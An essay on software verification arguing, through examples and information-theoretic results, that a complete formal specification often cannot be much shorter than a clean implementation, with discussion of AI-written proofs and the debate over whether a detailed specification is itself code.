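# Required Behavior as a Lower Limit on the Length of Software Specifications

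## Specifications, programs and the plan to review only the specification

A formal specification states, in a language with exact meaning, which behaviors of a program are acceptable. An implementation is a runnable program intended to satisfy a specification. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the implementation satisfies the specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. For decades, formal verification took too much work for most projects outside research because people had to write the proofs by hand. AI systems now write proofs in bulk, which has revived an old hope that a person could read only the specification, and not the code, if a machine checks the proof.

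Reviewing the specification instead of the code saves work only if the specification is easier to review. For a file system, a network protocol, a tax code or the part of a car's software that recognizes pedestrians, the required behavior may be so detailed that any adequate specification is about as long as the program.

Specialists do not all use "specification" in this sense. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that some participants at a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany counted nearly every software artifact as a specification, including code. Proof requires a specification in the narrower sense of a precise description of acceptable behavior.

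### Sorting as an example

Take a function that receives a list of whole numbers, *a*, and returns a list *b* with the same numbers in ascending order. Its specification has two clauses:

```
ordered:        b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j
same elements:  every value occurs in b exactly as often as in a
```

The specification needs both clauses, because a program that always returns the empty list satisfies the first and a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second. The second clause must also require each value to occur the same number of times in both lists. Otherwise a program could turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2], losing a number, and still meet the specification.

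Here is an implementation, the method known as insertion sort:

```
def sort(a):
    b = []
    for x in a:
        i = len(b)
        while i > 0 and b[i-1] > x:
            i = i - 1
        b.insert(i, x)
    return b
```

A correctness proof shows that the program refines the specification, meaning that the specification permits everything the program can do. For insertion sort, the proof shows that after *k* passes through the outer loop, *b* is in order and holds exactly the first *k* elements of *a*. This is true at the start, when *k* is zero and *b* is empty. Each pass keeps it true because the inner loop moves left past every element larger than *x* and then stops, so everything before the gap is at most *x* and everything after it is larger. When the outer loop ends, *k* equals the length of *a*, and both clauses of the specification follow. The proof must also show that the program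 stops. It does, because the outer loop runs once per element and *i* falls with every step of the inner loop.

A proof checker is a program that reads such an argument, written in a formal language, and confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The checker in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is called the kernel. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay in favor of building verified software on Lean, puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. Other programmers have rebuilt the kernel independently, and a presentation by Lean (2026) lists versions in Rust and Lean beside the C++ original. People can therefore rely on the checker without having to trust the AI that produced the proof.

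Specifications are also useful without proofs. A trace is a recorded sequence of a system's inputs and outputs, such as a call to the sorting function with [3, 1, 3] and the reply [1, 3, 3]. A test oracle is a specification in a form that can decide whether an observed behavior is acceptable. For sorting, it can be a few lines of code that evaluate the two clauses on a recorded call. The verdict applies only to that call. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* points out that benchmarks of AI coding have the same limit, because they run code against a finite set of checks, and code that passes them all may still fail on other inputs.

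With whole numbers, only one output satisfies both clauses. But if the list holds customer records and the specification asks for order by surname, two customers named Smith may appear in either order. A precise specification that permits more than one behavior in some situations is called a loose specification. This one is good enough if nobody minds how customers with the same surname are ordered.

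### The plan

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) describes the plan in *Prediction*. People use a formal language to define the properties they want. An AI writes the program and a proof that the program has those properties. If the proof is invalid, the proof checker rejects it and the AI tries again, so it does no harm if the AI sometimes produces nonsense. Kleppmann argues that once a proof passes, people need not look at the code any more than they look at the machine code a compiler produces.

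The labor required had held back formal verification. Kleppmann's example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of program. If AI writes the proofs, the remaining task is to define the specification correctly, which Kleppmann says still takes expertise and careful thought.

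The proof-writing half of the plan now works. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to the verification language F\*, describes a garbage collector (the part of a language's runtime that reclaims unused memory) for which AI agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Those proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). No one could read that much, but the plan only requires people to review the specification.

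*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026) describes AI agents that wrote cryptographic and network software at the German company secunet, under a human supervisor who wrote neither code nor proofs. The proof tool discharged 49,280 proof obligations. One component implemented SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. The agent swapped two fields when deriving the session keys, but the proof tool still discharged every obligation. The opening handshake with an independent SSH program also succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed. The proofs for that component covered only run-time errors such as overflow, and nobody had specified the order of the fields. A proof could have caught the fault only if the specification had contained the key-derivation formula, which is the same formula the program contains.

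### The premise and the contrary claim

Supporters of the plan often argue from mathematics. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) takes Fermat's Last Theorem as the model. The proof is beyond most people, but the statement is short, and Miranda argues that a person who holds only the statement, definitions and assumptions in mind has "a much smaller object" to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) has since presented a computer-checked proof of that one-sentence theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

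The analogy leaves out the program, though. A theorem has a statement and a proof, while verified software has a specification, a proof and a program. A specification can be far shorter than the proof, or far easier to write, as Kleppmann says, without being shorter or easier to write than the program. It should be compared with the program because the reviewer would otherwise read the code. Similarly, Kleppmann's compiler spares people the machine code, but someone still has to get the source right.

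Bugrara (2019) states in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* that formal verification presupposes specifications that are much simpler to understand than the program. When the specification is longer or harder to read than the code, Bugrara writes, the usefulness of verification becomes unclear.

The contrary claim is that for some systems, no complete specification is much shorter than a clean implementation. A specification is complete if it rules out every behavior the people responsible would reject. It can leave choices open, as long as they would accept every behavior it permits. A clean implementation is a readable, well-structured program for the task, without optimization or leftover code. The claim uses a clean implementation for comparison because almost any specification looks short beside a program with twenty years of patches. A short specification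 of sorting does not refute the claim, which covers only some systems. Establishing it takes more than one bloated example, since it must hold for every possible complete specification of such a system. *The Specification Spectrum* describes a similar idea, "specification inversion", in which someone must first write a flawless and comprehensive specification of an AI-generated system to prove it entirely correct.

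Much of the apparent evidence for the premise comes from specifications that are short because they are incomplete. An AI agent converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem takes four lines, but a compressor and decompressor that both copy their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The library's existing test suite checked that the Lean version behaved like the real zlib.

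Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, offers what looks like a direct measurement. An AI wrote a simulated bank-transfer service whose code nobody inspected. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, while the central property stayed the same: a transfer never changes the total amount of money across all accounts. But a bank that refuses every transfer also conserves money. So does one that debits the wrong customer, and the AI's first formal version of the transfer rules did in fact permit a debit from an account that the stated user did not own. Farchi found this by review, since the conservation proof could not expose it. Scheduling also needed specification text of its own, with a clock, a store of planned transfers and rules for executing them. One property stayed constant while the full description grew. (Farchi checked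 the property as an oracle during runs and did not prove that the code refines the specification.)

Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, tried to write only specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The solver had a simple specification, but Spiwack judged that the parser and the command-line interface could not really be given one. Spiwack still had to read the generated code carefully, partly because the specification did not cover how the algorithm worked, and some of that code was slow. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, grants that AI has made formal verification mainstream but objects that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified.

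### Shorter, clearer or cheaper to check

"Easier to review" can mean several things, and the contrary claim can be true in one sense and false in another. The most exact sense is length in characters, and information theory puts a lower limit on that length.

Two specifications with the same meaning can differ in how hard they are to understand, and experiments can measure the difference. Chechik and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ilia Shevrin and Shahar Maoz gave 181 participants logical formulas from a set of 59 and recorded response times and errors. Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. A specification can also help even if it is as long as a program. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For example, insertion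 sort could be the specification for an optimized library routine. The reader would then have to understand eight plain lines instead of the routine's intricate ones, but would save nothing compared with reading a clean implementation, because those eight lines are already a clean implementation.

The effort of checking a specification is a separate matter, because checking means comparing the text with what people wanted. A long table of rates may be tedious but easy to check if the official table is at hand, while a single dense formula may take a day. Reviewers can miss faults even in short specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 small programming problems with formal specifications and compares it with attempts to prove the same material. Review alone caught 9 faults, in cases where a proof of the wrong statement had succeeded. Both methods caught another 3, and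 proof attempts alone caught 2 that had passed review.

Tools can do some of this work. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test of whether language models can repair real software with proofs, includes an audit in which one participant tries to write a program that satisfies the specification but that any reader would call wrong. If the participant succeeds, the specification is too weak. However, *SWE-Proof* acknowledges that mechanical checks cannot establish that a specification "is about the right thing".

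### What a count of lines leaves out

Most published sizes are in lines of code, because lines are easy to count, but counting conventions differ. Philipp leaves out comments and blank lines and counts 77,700 lines for the secunet collection. The collection's language keeps contracts, which are specifications of individual procedures, in the same files as the program, so this figure combines specification and program, whose sizes one would like to compare. Lines in different languages are also hard to compare. For example, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, written in notations with little in common.

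Libraries also affect the length of a specification. Bugrara wrote specifications for tiny contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. One six-line contract only returns its argument. Its specification takes about a dozen lines because it states how the call encodes the argument, what range the number may have and which status code signals success, all of which the source language leaves implicit. For a contract that takes an array, the verification library lacked a suitable term, so Bugrara added a rule to the library, which allowed a concise specification. It is not obvious whether that rule should count toward the specification's length, since other specifications can reuse it but someone has to read it at least once.

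The length of a specification may depend most on what counts as part of it. The network researcher Pamela Zave told the Dagstuhl seminar that 62 percent of the text of one large formal model existed only to check the model against the reality it describes. Including that text makes the specification more than two and a half times as long. It is similarly unclear what to count for Spiwack's solver. Its correctness proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds throughout the run. The invariant is about 50 lines long, and Spiwack got it wrong at first. Under a strict reading of the plan, it belongs to the proof, so the machine checks it and no reviewer needs to read it, even though a person wrote it.

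### Brooks on essential and accidental complexity

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known version of the idea that some complexity belongs to the task, whatever the notation. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) borrowed Aristotle's distinction between the essential and the accidental. Essential complexity lies in the interlocking concepts that make up a piece of software, while accidental complexity comes from expressing those concepts in a programming language and fitting them to a machine. High-level languages had removed much of the accidental kind, such as registers and individual bits, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks argued that no notation could remove the essential kind, and that descriptions that abstract it away often lose what matters about the software.

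Some essential complexity is also arbitrary. A physicist can hope for simple laws behind a messy phenomenon, but a programmer has to conform to institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times, and redesigning the software alone cannot simplify their rules. Brooks concluded that even a perfect proof of a program shows only that it meets its specification, and that the hardest part of the work is arriving at a complete and consistent specification. AI has largely removed his other objection, that proofs took too much labor, but the difficulty of specification remains.

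The behavior that people require can be much simpler than the essence of the program that produces it. The sorting specification, for example, leaves out the algorithm but still includes everything a user asked for. Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental complexity therefore doesn't show that a specification must be nearly as long as a clean implementation with little accidental complexity. Brooks was writing about effort, gave no measurements of length, and counted algorithms as part of the essence.

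Brooks named sorting as one of the rare tasks where a program generator can work from a statement of the problem, because a few parameters characterize it and the methods of solution are well known. Brooks thought ordinary software seldom has such neat properties. Participants at Dagstuhl also chose sorting when they wanted an example of a complete formal specification.

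## What information theory proves about the shortest specification

Brooks argued that some of a program's complexity belongs to its task, but gave no way to measure it. Information theory measures the complexity of an object, such as a text or a table, by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program can do little better than contain the whole record. Li and Vitanyi (1995) give every finite object, including automata and functions, a length in bits by counting the bits of its standard binary description. A character of ordinary program text takes eight bits.

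An object's complexities in two programming languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. Suppose the shortest Python program for some table is 9,000 bits long. A programmer can write a Python interpreter in C and attach the Python program to it as data. The shortest C program for the table therefore has at most 9,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter, and the same interpreter works for every other table. A C interpreter written in Python gives the same result in the other direction. The constant hardly matters for large objects, though it can exceed the rest of the program's length for small ones.

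Specifications describe behavior, so their length should be compared with that of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. Compressing the text of an existing program does not measure this length. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that a compressed text still holds everything in the original, including dead code that never affects a result.

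### Counting descriptions

There is one binary text of length zero, and there are two of length one, four of length two and 2^k of length k. Adding these up gives the number of texts shorter than n bits:

```
1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n-1)  =  2^n - 1
```

There are 2^n objects of n bits but only 2^n − 1 texts shorter than n bits, and each text can describe only one object. At least one n-bit object therefore has no description shorter than itself. Most of the others can be shortened only slightly, if at all. Fewer than 2^(n−k) texts are shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one object in 2^k has a description that saves more than k bits.

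Suppose a shipping company has 500 tariffs, one for each destination. Each is a whole number of cents from 0 to 65,535, and the tariffs are independent, so knowing 499 of them gives no clue to the last. Each tariff takes 16 bits, so the table takes 8,000 bits, and there are 2^8,000 possible tables. A complete specification has to rule out every wrong charge, so two different tables cannot share a specification. By the counting argument, fewer than one table in a million has a specification shorter than 7,980 bits, whatever specification language the company uses. The same argument applies to programs, because each program charges by only one table.

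The two texts would also look alike. The specification would state that the charge equals the weight times the destination's tariff, and list the 500 tariffs. The program would look up the tariff in the same list and multiply it by the weight. In either text, the list takes about 3,000 characters when written in decimal digits with separators, and the rest takes a line or two. Proving that the program meets the specification would be easy but would not save the reviewer any work.

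The result depends on the tariffs being independent of one another. If each were 3 percent higher than the one before, a single line could replace the list in both the program and the specification. The result also depends on each shipment having only one acceptable charge, because a specification that permits a margin of error covers many tables and can be shorter.

### Turning a specification into a program

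Counting shows that most tables have no short specification, but it doesn't identify any of them. Another argument applies to a single specification, which it turns into a program that is longer only by a fixed amount.

Fix a programming language and a proof system that is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Let S be a specification that some program provably meets. Then build a program Q that works like this:

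1. Q contains the text of S.
2. When Q receives an input, it generates all finite texts in order of length and runs a proof checker on each.
3. It stops at the first text that is a valid proof that some program p halts on every input and always gives an output that S permits.
4. It runs p on the input and returns the result.

The search in step 3 must end, because at least one program has such a proof and Q eventually reaches it. Since the proof system is sound, p meets S. The order of the search never changes, so Q finds the same p every time. Q's outputs are therefore p's outputs, so Q also meets the input-output requirements of S.

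What remains is to count the text of Q. Write |S| for the length of S. The rest of Q consists of the search loop, the proof checker and an interpreter that runs p, all of which are the same for every specification. Let c be their combined length. Q then has length |S| + c, plus a little extra to mark where S begins and ends inside the program. The shortest program that meets S cannot be longer than Q, so, ignoring the little extra:

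```
length of shortest program meeting S  ≤  |S| + c

|S|  ≥  length of shortest program meeting S  -  c
```

To apply this to the contrary claim, let M be the length of the shortest program whose outputs the people responsible would always accept. Any program that meets a complete specification has acceptable outputs, so it is at least M bits long. A complete specification therefore cannot be shorter than M − c. The argument requires that some program provably meets the specification, but the plan to review specifications instead of code requires this too.

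The limit applies only to outputs. If S also requires an answer within a second, p meets that requirement but Q does not, because Q has to find p first.

Q is in effect Kleppmann's version of the plan with blind enumeration in place of the AI.

### Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm

The idea behind Q comes from research on fast algorithms. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a universal search for problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is one, since anybody can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Levin's search runs all programs in parallel and checks their outputs. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, so if it solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

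Lipton and Regan (2014) concluded in *Does Program Size Matter?* that if any fast factoring program exists, a short one does too. The short program is a variant of Levin's search. On large enough numbers, it settles on a fast factoring program and runs it, even if that program is enormous. "Fast" here means only that the running time eventually grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, so the short program could be too slow to use on numbers of practical size.

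Levin's search needs a quick way to check each answer, and many specifications do not provide one. Hutter's algorithm instead searches for proofs about whole programs. It starts from an existing program or from a formal specification of a function. It spends 10 percent of its time listing proofs, 10 percent computing the time limits that those proofs guarantee, and 80 percent running the program with the best limit so far. For any program that provably computes the function within a provable time limit, Hutter's algorithm needs at most five times that limit, plus the time it spends computing the limit and starting up. Hutter also proved that a version of the algorithm is at most a constant longer than the shortest provably equivalent program.

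*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) compares the two time bounds. Levin's multiplies the running time by a factor that is exponential in the length of the program, while Hutter's adds a start-up term that is exponential in the length of the proof. For a proof of 125 characters (1,000 bits), which is far shorter than the seL4 proof, Hutter's start-up term is more than 10^300 steps.

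### The gap between the shortest program and a clean one

Q is short, but it is not a clean implementation, because it contains no code for the task. To find out how Q treats a given input, a reader would have to work from S, which the reviewer was going to read anyway.

The plan could not even produce Q. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that a proof system cannot prove such a search correct, because the proof would also establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A checker for the same proof system would therefore never accept Q. A checker for a stronger system could, as a reader of Lipton and Regan's post noted.

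The lower limit on specifications applies to easy tasks such as sorting as well as to network protocols. Any program becomes a specification when a clause is added requiring the same outputs. The shortest complete specification is therefore never much longer than M, and the search argument shows that it is never much shorter than M − c. If sorting allows a larger relative saving, it must be because its clean implementation is further from the shortest possible program, or because the lengths involved are so small that the constant dominates.

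So the possible saving in length depends on how much longer a clean implementation is than M. For the tariff table, the two are almost equal, so a complete specification can't be much shorter than the code. If a clean implementation of some other system were ten times as long as M, the theorem would allow a complete specification a tenth as long as the code. But it doesn't show how to find that specification or guarantee that anyone could read it.

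The constant c can also be large enough to eliminate the limit. Q contains a proof checker, and one such checker, Lean's kernel, has a few thousand lines. At 3,000 lines of 30 characters each, the kernel alone would take 90,000 characters, or 720,000 bits, while the tariff table has 8,000 bits. M minus c is then negative, so the search argument gives no information about the table, and only the counting argument does. A system whose shortest program has tens of millions of bits would keep most of its limit. Adding proof search to the programming language as a built-in command would make c tiny, but every specification would then become a program with one extra word, and comparing the lengths of specifications and programs would no longer be informative.

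### Why nobody can calculate the limit for TCP

TCP, the protocol that delivers data across the Internet reliably and in order, might well have a large M. To apply the theorem, someone would first have to show that no short program behaves acceptably. Writing a TCP program only gives an upper limit on M, because a shorter program may exist.

No algorithm computes the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. For a fixed text, a computer can approach the value from above by running more and more programs and keeping the shortest one that produces the text. Hutter notes that this fails for functions, because no general method can decide whether two programs agree on every input. A computer can still approach the length of the shortest *provably* equivalent program from above, but nobody would know when it had reached the final value.

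Proving a lower limit directly does not work either. The argument goes back to Chaitin's work on how many bits of axioms a set of theorems requires. Suppose somebody could prove in Lean, for some specification, that a program p meets it and that every program meeting it is longer than ten million bits. We could then write a program that searches through all proofs until it finds such a pair, for any specification, and then runs p. This program consists of a proof checker, an interpreter, a search loop and the number ten million, so it is far shorter than ten million bits. Yet it meets the specification because it runs p, which contradicts the proven lower limit. If Lean's logic is sound, no such pair of proofs exists.

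A sound proof system therefore cannot prove a lower limit much larger than the length of a program that searches the system's proofs. This holds for TCP and for every other specification that some program provably meets. The counting argument proves that nearly all large tables are incompressible, but nobody can prove that a particular table of ten million bits is. People can still collect evidence, for example by trying hard to shorten a program and failing.

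Lower limits on program length are hard to prove, even when the limit is only one page. Most experts expect that no fast program of any length solves SAT, the problem that Spiwack's solver handles. Lipton and Regan recall a challenge to prove something weaker, that no fast SAT program fits on one page. They found it shocking that even this appeared hopeless.

### Languages that force programs to be long

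When programs are restricted in what they may do, the shortest program for a function can be provably far longer than a description of it. Manuel Blum proved one such theorem in a 1967 paper on the size of machines, and Harper restates it for programming languages in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014). The theorem concerns total languages, in which every program eventually stops. For any total language and any rate of growth, such as 2^(2^n), some function can be written in that language, but its shortest program there is larger, by the chosen factor, than its shortest program in a language that permits endless loops.

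Harper explains that a program in a total language must contain the reason it stops, and for some functions that reason is long. The greatest common divisor is a mild example. In an ordinary language, a program can keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until one of them reaches zero. The function can also be written in Gödel's T, a small total language in which every loop counts down by one, but Harper calls the code "rather painful". Libraries can hide the awkward patterns, but they make the program somewhat slower.

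The theorem need not threaten verified software, even though many proof assistants require functions to terminate. Harper points out that the termination proof can be kept separate from the code, as it is in the plan, so that it does not lengthen the program. Blum's theorem guarantees only that bad cases exist. Harper admits that they might never arise in practice, but takes the trouble with common divisors as a sign that natural problems can be affected too.

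Meyer and Fischer (1971), in *Economy of description by automata, grammars, and formal systems*, showed that a context-free grammar can be far smaller than the smallest finite automaton for the same set of texts. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building texts, of the kind that defines the syntax of a programming language. A finite automaton reads a text once and accepts or rejects it, with a fixed number of states as its only memory. For sets of texts that have both, no computable function of the grammar's size, not even a tower of exponentials, limits the size of the smallest automaton.

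Salomaa, Smith and Salomaa (2023), in *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata*, describe an idea of Juris Hartmanis that makes the result easier to believe. A small program can run for an extremely long time before it halts, and the complete record of such a run is one very long text. Any other text contains a simple error, such as a step that does not follow from the one before. With a suitable encoding, a modest grammar can generate every text that contains such an error, and therefore every text except the correct record. A deterministic automaton, which never has a choice of next state, needs at least as many states as the record has characters to accept the same set of texts. Since no computable function of a program's length limits how long it can run before it halts, none limits the size of the automaton.

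Small changes in the notation can remove the effect. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack for extra memory. In *On Measuring Non-Recursive Trade-Offs*, Gruber, Holzer and Kutrib (2009) report that converting a deterministic pushdown automaton to a finite automaton, where that is possible, increases its size at most triply exponentially. For nondeterministic pushdown automata, which are equivalent to grammars, there is no computable limit on the increase. According to Salomaa and colleagues, Hartmanis showed that nondeterministic pushdown automata can be shorter than deterministic ones by more than any computable function, even when each nondeterministic one comes with a proof that an equivalent deterministic one exists.

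These results are poor evidence about clean implementations, because nobody has to write a parser as a finite automaton. A programmer who has the grammar can combine it with a general parsing routine. The resulting program is longer than the grammar by a constant.

### Temporal logic and the size of machines

Temporal logic is closer to what engineers use. Its formulas describe how signals change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Synthesis tools can build a machine from a formula. The best-known version is linear temporal logic (LTL).

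Finkbeiner and Klein (2016), in *Bounded Cycle Synthesis*, construct short LTL formulas that only huge machines can satisfy. For each number n, they give a formula, with length proportional to n, that describes a monitor watching two groups of n requests and their responses. The monitor must raise a signal infinitely often if a certain relation between the groups always holds, and must eventually stop raising it if the relation fails. It therefore has to store, for each combination of open requests in one group, what has happened in the other group since. The number of states it needs grows doubly exponentially in n. For comparison, 2^(2^n) is about 4.3 billion when n is 5. The number of cycles, which are closed paths through the states, grows triply exponentially.

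A program with many states can still be short, though. *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (Fearnley, Peled and Schewe, 2012) gives the example of a counter with n binary digits, which has 2^n states but a small program. A 32-bit counter has more than four billion states and needs one variable.

The number of cycles in a machine can exceed the length of its specification by even more. Finkbeiner and Klein produce the third exponential by adding a single requirement, that a new output repeat a new input one step later. The machine must now store one more bit, so each state on a cycle splits into two. If the original cycle had n states, the new machine has at least 2^n cycles. In a program, the same addition takes one variable and an assignment or two.

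Fearnley and colleagues therefore measured machines by the size of a program. They worked mainly with CTL, a temporal logic that can also describe branching futures, and proved that every CTL formula that some machine can satisfy has a small program if and only if the complexity classes PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input's length, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. Researchers widely believe that the classes differ, in which case some short formulas have no small program.

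This is compatible with the search argument, under which a specification always yields a program that is longer only by a constant, because Fearnley and colleagues count a program as small only if its working memory is limited as well as its text. Without the memory limit, a program can contain the formula and a general synthesis routine, so its text is never much longer than the formula. Their own construction is similar. After each input, the program tries one output after another until it finds one that still leaves a way to satisfy the formula in future. It does not store the enormous machine, but it may take exponential time to respond. Requiring quick responses as well leads to another condition that most researchers think is false.

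Fearnley and colleagues also suggest that the formulas engineers actually write may have small programs. They reason that a proof that some family of formulas lacks small programs would settle whether PSPACE equals EXPTIME, which they regarded as extremely difficult. This seems weak support, because the difficulty of a proof about the worst cases is little evidence about ordinary ones.

Finkbeiner and Klein's practical example is much smaller than their theorem would suggest. They synthesized one component of a controller for AMBA, a standard for connecting the parts of a chip. A standard tool produced a machine with 14 states and 61 cycles. Minimizing the states gave 7 states and 19 cycles, and limiting the cycles as well gave 7 states and 7 cycles. They wanted simpler machines that programmers could inspect, because many people find the exact meaning of a program much easier to understand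 than that of a temporal formula.

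## Whether a complete specification is a program in another language

In a comic strip that circulates among programmers, two people discuss specifications that would replace coders, and one jokes that a specification precise enough to do that already has a name, "code". *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (Conffab, 2026) is by a software engineer who would largely have agreed with the joke until late 2025. The joke is a broader claim than its opposite because it covers every program.

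### Gonzalez and the Symphony specification

Gabriella Gonzalez turned the comic into an argument in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all:

1. An AI agent can reliably build a working program only from a document that supplies the necessary detail, because the agent cannot read minds.
2. A document with that much detail has to become code, or English so structured that it strongly resembles code.
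3. The document is therefore not simpler than the code, and writing it saves no labor.

Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI system that takes open tasks from an issue tracker and gives each one to a coding agent. OpenAI published Symphony as a specification in English, along with an implementation in Elixir, and invited readers to have their own agents build it in other programming languages.

Much of the document does look like code. It lists the fields of each record with their types, as a database schema would. It has pseudocode for starting the service. It also gives a formula for how many milliseconds to wait before retrying a failed task:

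```
delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), agent.max_retry_backoff_ms)
```

With the default maximum of five minutes, the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and then five minutes each time. A program with exactly these waits needs the same formula or an equivalent one.

Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell from this document. The result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program ran without error messages but made no progress on a sample task, creating an empty git repository. The document was already one sixth the size of the Elixir implementation, and Gonzalez compares enlarging it to Borges's story about a map as big as the empire it depicts. She adds that most implementations of the data format YAML do not fully conform to its very detailed specification either.

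### Older versions of the argument

Gonzalez relies on Edsger Dijkstra for the second premise. In the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra considered a proposal to let people instruct computers in their native languages, which would require more work from the computer and supposedly less from people. He objected that moving an interface can change the total amount of work as well as how it is divided, because communicating across the interface is work too, and a badly chosen interface can increase the work on both sides. He also argued that formal symbols help people, because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language.

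Dijkstra is arguing for formal languages, and the two clauses of the sorting specification are already written in one. His argument therefore counts against vague English, but it gives no reason to think that a precise specification must describe a procedure.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that specifications of algorithms are "concise and tidy", whereas those of real systems are immense and "frequently of the same order of magnitude as the systems themselves". Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railroad, which used more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for uphill and downhill. They also cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in any real production system.

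De Millo and colleagues mainly argued that nobody would ever read or believe long proofs about programs. Proof checkers and AI have largely answered that argument, but the paper's point about specifications does not depend on who writes the proofs. Lipton (2022), in *discussion about proving again*, still called the correctness of real systems "very case based". However, the paper gave no measurements, and "the same order of magnitude" is a loose standard. Symphony's document meets it at one sixth of the program's size, which would still save a reviewer most of the reading.

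### What the one-sixth figure shows

The Symphony document was shorter than the program, but it was not enough to produce a working program. Gonzalez emphasizes this failure, which has two possible explanations, but does not trace its cause.

The Haskell program may have violated the document. For example, the document requires that a request for approval never leave a run stalled indefinitely. If the program got stuck on such a request, the agent made a mistake, and trying to prove that the program met a formal version of that requirement would have exposed it. The failure would then not be a reason to lengthen the specification.

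The program may instead have done everything the document required and still not worked, in which case the document was incomplete. Completing it might take one more sentence or thousands, and a single failed build isn't enough to determine which.

The ratio of one sixth is also neither an upper nor a lower limit on the relative length of a complete specification. The document is longer than necessary because one part repeats the configuration settings, with a note that this is "intentionally redundant" to help coding agents. The Elixir program includes an optional web dashboard, whose design the document leaves open. According to Lossless Group's *Symphony*, a profile of the project, OpenAI labels the Elixir version a prototype for evaluation only, so it may not be a clean implementation.

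OpenAI's engineers had better results. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built the Elixir version of Symphony in one attempt. They also had it build Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and used the results to find ambiguities in the document. They say it succeeded in every language but don't explain how they judged success.

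*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports success with a much shorter document, a 926-word specification of a coding agent, written by an AI. Claude Code implemented it in a single Python file. The new agent then implemented the same specification again, and Monperrus checked both programs against it by hand. This is good evidence that an agent can build from a document that doesn't resemble code. It is weaker evidence about length, because a coding agent calls a language model for the difficult part of its work, so the program can be short as well. Monperrus also advises treating any behavior the specification doesn't describe as intentionally undefined, which is safe only if nobody would object to what the program does in those cases. Monperrus leaves open whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words.

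### Wayne's reply

Hillel Wayne answered the comic in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* (2026). A specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and code is one of them. If the set has more than one member, the specification and the code are different.

Wayne's example is a client who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometers. Many programs fit the request, including some the client would dislike. The client then adds that it should be a text box on a website, which excludes some of these programs but still leaves open whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Wayne calls a specification sufficient if the client would be satisfied with any program that meets it, so a sufficient specification can leave some details open. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) applies a similar standard to utility programs that an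 AI rebuilt from their manuals. A program counts as correct if it implements what the manual describes, even if its output does not match the original's character for character.

A sufficient specification in Wayne's sense is almost the same as a complete one, but Wayne adds the condition "within reason". A converter that also mines cryptocurrency doesn't count, because it isn't a good-faith attempt. A proof checker can't test for good faith, so it would accept the miner unless the specification excluded it. A specification for the plan is therefore longer, because it has to state some of what Wayne's client can leave unsaid.

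Wayne's argument also implies nothing about length. Renaming a variable turns one program into another with the same behavior, so every set of acceptable programs has more than one member. Even a specification consisting of a program's full text and a clause requiring the same outputs allows more than one program, but its reviewer would still have to read the whole program.

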